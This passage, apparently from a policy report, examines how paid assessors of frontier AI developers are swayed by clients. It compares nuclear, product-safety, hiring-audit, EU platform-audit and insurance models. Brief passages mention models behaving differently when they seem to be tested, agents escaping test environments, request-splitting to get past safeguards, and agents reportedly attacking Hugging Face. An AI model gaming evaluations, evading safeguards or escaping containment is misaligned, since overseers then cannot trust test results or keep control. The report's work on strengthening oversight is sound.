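- For most of the twentieth century it had no serious American competitor, so a manufacturer could not easily find a more lenient laboratory.
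- Its tests are written down in detail and ask for physical results, such as whether a part overheats.
- Its inspectors visit factories without notice to check that the goods on the production line still match the sample that passed.
- Faulty toasters start fires fairly often, which tells UL when a standard is too weak.

The nuclear industry is a closer match for frontier AI because it has few companies and a risk of rare, very large accidents. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer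 considers them when setting premiums. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible for this improvement, because the public regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

INPO works largely because another meltdown anywhere in the country might turn the public against every company's reactors. The utilities also had little reason to hide safety lessons from each other, since most of them sold electricity in separate regions. And INPO could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. It complained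 directly to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

The arrangement has flaws. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the commission had noticed it. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot see how its peers have graded it. Operators may speak more frankly as a result, but the public has to trust the industry that the grades are honest.

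Frontier developers might also suffer for one another's mistakes, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal to rivals how a company trains its models. No American regulator has a general power to shut down a frontier developer. Without limited competition and a regulator with that power, an AI version of INPO could easily end up protecting its members instead of checking them.

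### What carries over to AI

AI assessors will probably also be tempted to please the clients who pay them. That temptation affected auditors of dust, exhaust fumes, fire exits and mortgages, in rich and poor countries, and nothing about AI suggests that its assessors are immune. The remedies used in those industries are harder to apply to AI.

#### Few clients

In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked at the participating plants. An auditor that annoyed one plant could find work at another, and random assignment made it hard for a plant to make a deal with its next auditor in advance. With six frontier AI developers and perhaps three or four competent assessors, they would all soon know each other. Learning how a developer works also takes a long time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must put effort into understanding a client, as in finance, it may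 be better to assign them for longer than a year. Longer assignments would let auditors keep using what they had learned, but would also give them and the developers more time to become friendly.

Having so few frontier developers also makes it difficult to learn which reforms work. The Gujarat experiment's 473 plants were too few to test each part of the reform package separately, so an experiment on six developers will not give a clear answer. A government could run a large enough trial on more common products, such as customer-service chatbots, and apply the lessons with some caution to frontier models.

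#### Unsettled test methods

Gujarat's re-checks worked because there was a right answer. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the engineers measured dust the same way. But if two teams test Marlpit's safeguards and only one gets the model to write malware, the other may have been dishonest or just less inventive. Paying assessors for matching the re-check could even discourage them from trying a new attack that the second team is unlikely to think of.

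Re-checks are easier for AI in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can test the same model months later. That team can also rerun the first team's attacks to check the reported results. This would catch invented results, which seem to have been common in Gujarat, but it would be less likely to catch an assessor who avoided the tests most likely to reveal problems.

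New York's experience with newer cars suggests that tests should leave the assessor little discretion. But a fixed test is easier to prepare for. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only until the test ended. AI models that behave more cautiously when they seem to be at an AI lab can produce the same kind of false result, even if nobody planned it.

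AI assessors are also nearly as exposed to deception as TÜV was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the assessor has to take on trust from the company. An assessor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible and place the best current work at the lowest. A developer could get a clean report at that level even if it had hidden something important.

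#### Rare and very large harms

UL corrected its standards after fires revealed their flaws, and ruptured implants eventually exposed PIP's fraud. If an AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, the first sign of a flaw in its inspection could be a catastrophe. The rating agencies also had no early warning, because few mortgage securities defaulted while house prices were rising, and careless ratings looked as good as careful ones.

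The threat of ruin after a disaster does not solve this problem. Andersen had a famous name and some 85,000 employees to protect, and it collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy. That risk had not made its Houston office more careful, perhaps because nobody there expected to be caught.

Because accidents are rare, INPO counted the small events that might lead to one, such as unplanned shutdowns. The equivalents for AI could include safeguards that fail in use, agents that get out of a test environment, and people who have access to weights when they shouldn't. Marlpit's forty contractors would count even if none of them had ever copied a file. These events are common enough to compare over time and between companies. But the developer would usually be the first to know about such an event, so the count would depend on the developer reporting it. A company that looked harder for problems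 would also seem less safe than one that didn't look. An unplanned shutdown at a nuclear plant is harder to hide, because the plant stops supplying electricity and the regulator requires a report.

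## What have legally required algorithm audits achieved?

Two laws already make companies hire outside auditors for their algorithms. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out in 2024. Neither law was written for frontier models, but both let companies choose their auditors, as Illinois will from 2028.

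### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

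The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to Marlpit's New York office, and the software puts forward 100 of the men and 60 of the women:

- Selection rate for men: 100 / 200 = 50%
- Selection rate for women: 60 / 150 = 40%
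- Impact ratio for women: 40% / 50% = 0.8

American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If the software had rejected one more woman, Marlpit's ratio would have fallen just below 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so Marlpit could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking that law, though it might be breaking others.

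The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but not for age or disability. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. For example, Marlpit might score 50 men and 50 women and interview only the top ten. If 25 of each sex score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if all ten interviews go to men.

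The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgment. The definition excludes anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor during the audit or has a significant financial interest in either. It requires no qualifications and does not stop the auditor from taking a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

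In one of the rule's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data from several of its customers. The vendor, which would lose the most from a bad result, can therefore provide the evidence.

### A search for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students searched in autumn 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The sample of 391 employers came mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it skewed towards professional jobs.

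| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through more than a dozen pages, and struggled to tell the audits from privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers later wrote to the employers and learned from their replies of two audits the search had missed.

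The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites may not all have been breaking the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it doesn't use a hiring tool, because it decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or because it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. They therefore could not count how many employers were required to comply.

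### Why so few were visible

Employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

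Some employers may have gone further and stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others avoiding them even though nobody was enforcing the law. Some employers may therefore have published no audit because the law led them to drop the tools. Whether that helps applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require employers to audit recruiters.

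Covered employers faced little risk of enforcement by the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its then commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department relied on complaints and received few, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants may not know that software screened them.

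In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

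According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had made of employers with published audits. This makes the city's record look worse, because the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and had not looked for those that had published nothing.

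The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to follow up fully on the possible violations the comptroller had found, which were arguably the most important recommendations.

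Enforcement may be changing under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, has a new research division, and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools, but its warnings are mostly about pricing and subscriptions.

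Employers also have a financial reason to keep an audit private. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The law sets no passing ratio, so publishing a low one does not protect the employer and gives a rejected applicant evidence. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though they could not establish why.

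This probably makes the published results look better than the tools are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule.

### What the published audits missed

The audits' narrow scope better explains why the published ones are of so little use than why so few were published. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an auditor examines only the tool or the whole hiring decision. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

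*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the results. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns for civil rights, but the team has published its data and code. In more than a year of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because an audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count.

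The audits had several problems that a reader of the summary could easily miss:

- Employers can share an audit that pools data from all of a vendor's customers. An employer's published ratios may therefore include very little of its own hiring, or none if it has never used the tool.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, which can't reveal anything about how the tool treats people.
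- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information.

Missing information can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose another 50 people applied to Marlpit without stating their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the software selected all 50, the rate would be 110 out of 200, or 55%, and the ratio would rise to 1.1. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the pessimistic assumption to each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

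One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked information on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is consistent with the worry that auditors favor the clients who pay them, but it doesn't prove bias, because employers can withhold audits that their tools fail.

The law permits most of these faults, so stricter enforcement alone would not fix them. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. That would cost little and would stop employers from quietly replacing a report. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law on hiring tools draws on New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there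 may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing, so employers have some reason to test.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their services create, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that under Article 37, the auditor judges "with a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company has met its obligations. Accountants use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes draft rules that also borrow from accounting by asking auditors to estimate the chance that a breach occurs, that the platform's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too.

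Large accounting firms conduct many of the required audits. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists EY reports on Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube and four other Google services. In total, EY audited at least ten services for five companies.

The DSA's independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The platform must also give it access to data and premises and answer its questions, which is more than Illinois guarantees for AI auditors. But the platform still picks the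 firm. In 2024 EY also audited the annual accounts of Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, so those clients could withdraw more business than the DSA audit alone.

The Act, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor's opinion to be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do. The Act lets it reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) says the platform must take the measures needed to carry the recommendations out. The platform later publishes the audit report and its response, with confidential material removed. Marlpit could refuse to fix its safeguards under such a law, but it would have to give its reasons in writing.

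### Auditors and the Commission

The European Commission enforces these duties on the same platforms, so its findings can be used to check the auditors' work. It opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024, the online marketplace AliExpress in March, and Facebook and Instagram in April, all before the first audits were due in late August. In October 2024 it opened a case against Temu, an online marketplace that had come under the rules only that year. The Commission therefore cannot have relied on a finding in a completed audit to start any of these investigations.

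In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. In October 2025 it had reached the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get data, and that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content.

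A platform's overall audit opinion doesn't reliably show whether its auditor caught such problems, because it combines dozens of obligations. A platform with a "negative" opinion may have failed on something unrelated to the Commission's case. A fair comparison looks at what the auditor and the Commission each concluded about the same duty in the same months. If an auditor had approved a platform's arrangements for researchers for a period in which the Commission found a breach, that would be good evidence of a weak audit, though not necessarily of a biased one.

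Even that comparison has limits, because a platform can still contest a preliminary finding and the auditor may have used a different test of compliance. The Act also allows an auditor to give no opinion on a point if the auditor explains why. An auditor that did this for everything under investigation would never contradict the Commission, but it would give no opinion on the subjects that worried the Commission most.

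The cases therefore show more clearly what the public enforcer contributed than whether client payment made the audits more lenient. The Commission chose its own questions, could demand internal documents, and could fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Auditors have wide access but can't punish anyone. Their yearly reports cover duties the Commission has no time to investigate, and give it a record to use later. Britain's Online Safety Act connects audits and enforcement more directly by letting the regulator, Ofcom, call for a report from a "skilled person" when it suspects a breach.

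### Six developers instead of thousands of employers

Finding out who has complied should be much easier for frontier AI. Illinois's thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for argument than a test of how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. With perhaps six companies to watch, one official could notice a missing report in an afternoon. But developers will have discretion over what the audit covers. Marlpit could narrow its Illinois audit by leaving a danger out of its safety framework, much as a New York employer can avoid an audit by describing its hiring process in the right way.

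Local Law 144 also shows the risk of giving an agency a technical subject without the staff to handle it. The department found one problem where the comptroller found 17, even though those audits were mostly simple division that anyone could check. Judging whether an auditor has tested Marlpit's safeguards properly is far harder. If the Illinois attorney general's office has nobody who can do that, it may accept poor audits without knowing it.

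No one has tested auditors under either law the way the Gujarat trial did. The comptroller's staff reviewed published audits, and Gerchick and colleagues analysed the figures in them, but neither group reran the hiring tools on the original applicants to check whether the auditors had reported accurately. The Commission's investigations come closer, but it chose platforms it already suspected, so the results cannot show how often auditors miss a breach on an ordinary platform. To find out, a regulator would have to re-check a random sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Illinois could plan for such re-checks before its first audits begin.

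## Can a different way of appointing and paying assessors remove the conflict?

New York City, the EU and Illinois all let the audited company choose its auditor. The table uses the earlier model to compare seven remedies, a few of which the EU already uses in a mild form. In that model, an assessor reports a fault if *pL* ≥ *qV*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the resulting loss, *q* is the chance that the assessor loses the client by being honest, and *V* is that client's value.

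| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the assessor, by choice or by lot | Lowers *q* | The assessor may suit the company badly, or try to please the regulator | Developers lobby to keep strict firms off the list |
| A levy on developers pays assessors from a common fund | Lowers *V*, if developers don't choose who gets the money | Someone has to set and collect the levy | Developers lobby for a levy too small to pay for thorough work |
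| A fixed term of several years with no early dismissal | Lowers *q* until renewal approaches | A poor assessor may stay for years | The developer alleges misconduct |
| Compulsory rotation | Lowers *V* and may raise *p* | Each new assessor has to learn the company's systems | The same staff return under another firm's name |
| A ban on selling advice to the company | Lowers *V* | The developer loses well-informed advice | A sister company sells the advice |
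| A second assessor re-checks a sample | Raises *p* | More work, and more people with access to secrets | Assessors who check one another go easy |
| Liability for false assurance | Raises *L* | Higher fees and fewer small assessors | Assessors write vague, heavily qualified opinions |

### Who appoints and who pays

If a regulator assigns the assessors, Marlpit cannot drop the assessor that found its forty contractors, and other developers cannot avoid that assessor either. Assessors therefore no longer get more work by being known as lenient.

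The assessor then depends on the regulator instead. An agency under political pressure could give work to firms that are lenient with a company officials favour or harsh on one they dislike. Drawing assessors at random from a list of qualified firms would limit this, but it might send hacking specialists to examine a biological risk. A separate list for each kind of risk would avoid the worst mismatches.

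A levy does little by itself, because if Marlpit still picks the firm, it still decides who receives the fund's money, as Duflo and colleagues warned about Gujarat. If someone outside Marlpit appoints the assessor, a levy stops Marlpit from underpaying a strict one. If assessments cost $5 million a year per developer, six developers would pay a total of $30 million a year. The fund should also buy the computing time assessors need, so they don't have to accept free use of a developer's models.

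### How long the assessor stays

Under a five-year appointment, *q* is close to zero at first and rises in the last year, when the assessor starts hoping for another term. Making the term non-renewable prevents that rise. Someone other than Marlpit also has to decide whether allegations of misconduct are true, or Marlpit could use an allegation to dismiss an assessor it dislikes.

Rotating assessors limits the fees that each can earn from one client, and the next assessor may discover what the last one hid. But the evidence for rotation alone is poor, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false readings.

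A ban on selling advice may also be too weak by itself. In the earlier example, Marlpit's future business was worth $5 million to the assessor, and an honest report had a 40% chance of losing it. If $2 million of that business is consulting, a ban cuts the expected cost of honesty from $2 million to $1.2 million, which is still slightly more than the $1 million expected cost of concealment.

### Re-checks and lawsuits

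Re-checking a random fifth of audits, as Gujarat did with pollution readings, would cover about one frontier developer a year. Re-checking a fifth of every audit would be better. After the assessor files its report, a second team could pick tests and records from the audit at random and repeat the work. An assessor that had hidden Marlpit's faulty safeguards would then have roughly a 20% chance of being caught, provided the second team recognised the fault when it looked.

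Private assessors should not do all the re-checking. With only a few firms, each would soon be checking the firm that had just checked it, as the big accounting firms did in Enron's day, and they could trade lenient reviews. Government testers have less reason to be lenient, but they would still have to treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

Making assessors liable for false assurance would let Ruth, the pharmacist, sue the firm that certified Marlpit. Lawsuits also raise *p*, because a court can order a firm to hand over its working papers. But a small specialist firm could not pay a large judgment, and fear of one might keep good evaluators out of the market. Limiting liability to assessors who knew a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, would deter fewer honest assessors.

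### Making an insurer the assessor

Weil would replace the hired assessor with a company that pays when its assessment is wrong. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer before setting a price, monitor it while the policy ran, and could require repairs as a condition of cover. It could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, who would then work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging any AI model.

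Suppose Marlpit pays $4 million a year for $100 million of cover, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year. Expected claims are $2 million, which leaves $2 million for costs and profit. If the faulty safeguards actually raise the chance to 6%, expected claims are $6 million, and an insurer that misses the fault loses at least $2 million a year on average. An insurer that finds the fault can charge more or insist on a repair, whereas an auditor paid the same $4 million would earn it whether or not it found the fault.

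Insurers have improved safety in this way before. Most US states require drivers to carry insurance, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with part of the 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining.

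But an insurer also wants to keep its clients. A rival that overlooks Marlpit's fault will quote a lower price and may win the business. The rival will eventually pay for the mistake, but insurers in a new market sometimes underprice deliberately to gain customers and collect data, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow security demands and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning clients' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

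Insurance also makes accidents cheaper for the insured company, which can make it careless. A large deductible, the part of each loss that Marlpit pays itself, reduces this problem. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall where companies already take too little care. Trout expects frontier developers to take too little care because they are racing for market share and could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster.

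An insurer's most serious weakness as an assessor is that it has little reason to tell the public what it finds. It wants fewer successful claims, and good lawyers can reduce those without preventing any harm. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Marlpit's insurer would want the forty contractors locked out but would not want Ruth's lawyer to learn about them.

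Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would make them liable for false ones. Trout favours strict liability for catastrophic harm. Marlpit would then have to pay even if it had been careful, so it would gain much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

### Can anyone set the price?

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and frontier AI has few. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more where the evidence is thin, so secretive developers would pay higher premiums. Nuclear insurers had little data, but by the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which Trout says was roughly right. A government report of the time estimated once in every 20,000 years.

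AI models are also much easier to test than reactors, because an insurer can attack one cheaply and as often as it likes. But AI models change every few months, which reactors did not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past losses quickly become a poor guide to future ones. An insurer can learn from tests that splitting a request gets round Marlpit's safeguards, but not how often criminals will do it or what a jury will award.

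Trout accepts that insurers may fall back on crude measures, such as a company's size and industry, to set premiums. Premiums would then discourage developers from releasing models widely, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The insurer could still refuse to cover Marlpit until it fixed a known fault, which is probably a more useful power than setting the premium.

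### What insurers are doing now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. By November, however, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

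Older policies often cover AI by accident, because they neither mention nor exclude it. AIUC estimates that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. AIUC does have a commercial interest, but it is still unclear what existing policies cover. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* pointed out that most cyber policies require a human attacker, so Hugging Face's policy might not pay.

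A few specialist insurers do offer explicit cover, and some of them check the product first. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI system performs worse than agreed. AIUC insures companies that pass its AIUC-1 certification. This is close to what Weil wants, but on a much smaller scale, because specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Frontier developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025. According to Sellers (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Before it went public, Anthropic warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related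 incident'*).

A law could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers would still have to agree to sell it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few would cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

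Trout would still require at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The law would also forbid developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive would defeat the purpose of Weil's plan, because Marlpit would once again own its assessor.

Trout suggests that developers supply the cover by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body of that kind, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts premiums after inspecting plants.

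Either way there would probably be only one insurer, so Marlpit could not shop around for a lenient one. But if courts judge carelessness by industry practice, a monopoly may prefer low standards, because a stricter norm would expose all its customers to more claims. Strict liability would remove that reason too. A mutual's customers would also own it, and six developers might all prefer an inspector that doesn't delay releases.

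### Losses too large for any insurer

If Marlpit has a $2 billion policy, its insurer pays $2 billion whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish between them. Weil wants public oversight of extreme and very unlikely disasters to continue, and concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor does.

Weil also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses are largely the same as those against catastrophes. This is convincing for protecting model weights and keeping agents inside their test environments, which matter in small incidents as well as large ones. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that rarely leads to everyday lawsuits could still give dangerous help to a skilled biologist.

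Most proposals for covering the largest losses borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. CSIS describes a similar structure for AI, with $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

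If six developers shared a $12 billion layer equally, Marlpit would owe $2 billion for a disaster at a rival. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published the argument that such shared liability would encourage developers to monitor one another and cooperate on safety. It might well do so before an accident, but afterwards all six would have a reason to argue that AI had not caused the damage. The investigators should therefore not depend on any of them.

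CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The law would have to define in advance which losses count as a single AI catastrophe and specify who decides. The comparison with nuclear power fits better if the scheme covers only frontier developers, who are fewer and easier to identify than nuclear operators.

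Government insurance can make developers careless if it is too cheap. The federal terrorism insurance programme, created after the 11 September 2001 attacks, shares insurers' largest losses, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this subsidy weakened the incentive to reduce risk. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance scheme that would charge AI developers according to their risk. The government would have the same problem as a private insurer in setting the price, but it could use classified test results. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could also give insurers summary scores from those tests.

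CSIS would prepare the state's layer now but activate it only when better data on losses is available. It would also have governments license IVOs to supply insurers with reliable information. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the report. CSIS replies to Weil that IVOs would have public licences and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify. Neither rule deals with Weil's main objection, that an IVO wants the developer to hire it again. CSIS's stronger point is that an insurer relying on an IVO would still have its own money at risk. The insurer could refuse to accept reports from an IVO it considered lax.

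### Six clients and a few assessors

Suppose only three firms can assess six frontier developers, one of which is Marlpit. In a random draw, Marlpit has a one-in-three chance of getting the same firm again. With compulsory rotation every three years, its first assessor would return after six years away. If a rival developer owns part of one firm and another lacks the right expertise, only one firm is left to assess Marlpit, and neither a draw nor rotation can change that.

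Having a regulator assign the firm would still help, because Marlpit could neither reward nor punish the only suitable one. The random draw matters less, and in such a small market rotating people makes more sense than rotating firms. A firm could replace its two lead assessors in different years, so that one always knew Marlpit's systems. The levy could also pay for new assessors to train alongside experienced ones until there were enough firms for a proper draw.

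Several of these remedies work better together. In the earlier example, honesty was more profitable for an assessor with only $3 million to lose only if the chance of exposure was at least 67%. If a regulator appoints the assessor for a fixed term and *q* falls from 40% to 10%, the required chance of exposure falls to about 17%. Also banning $2 million of consulting lowers it to 10%. Re-checking a fifth of every audit would then be enough, though neither the re-checks nor the ban would have been enough without the change in who appoints the assessor.

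Other remedies conflict with each other. Frequent rotation prevents the long terms that let assessors learn how a developer works, and heavy liability could drive out the small firms needed for a random draw of assessors. Brundage and colleagues accept that the shortage of experts may require other safeguards in place of the usual independence rules, but they want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any exceptions.

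Insurance works better alongside an appointed assessor than in place of one. The assessor would send its full report to the regulator and the insurer, and publish a summary. The insurer, with its own money at stake, could order more tests before offering cover, and these would serve as a second re-check. Insurance adds little protection against biological weapons and other risks beyond the policy limit, so government testers should concentrate their re-checks on those risks.

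## Who checks the certifiers?

Re-checks, random draws and licences all depend on someone who can tell a good assessor from a bad one. For certificates, an accreditation body usually makes that judgment.

### From a certificate to a government

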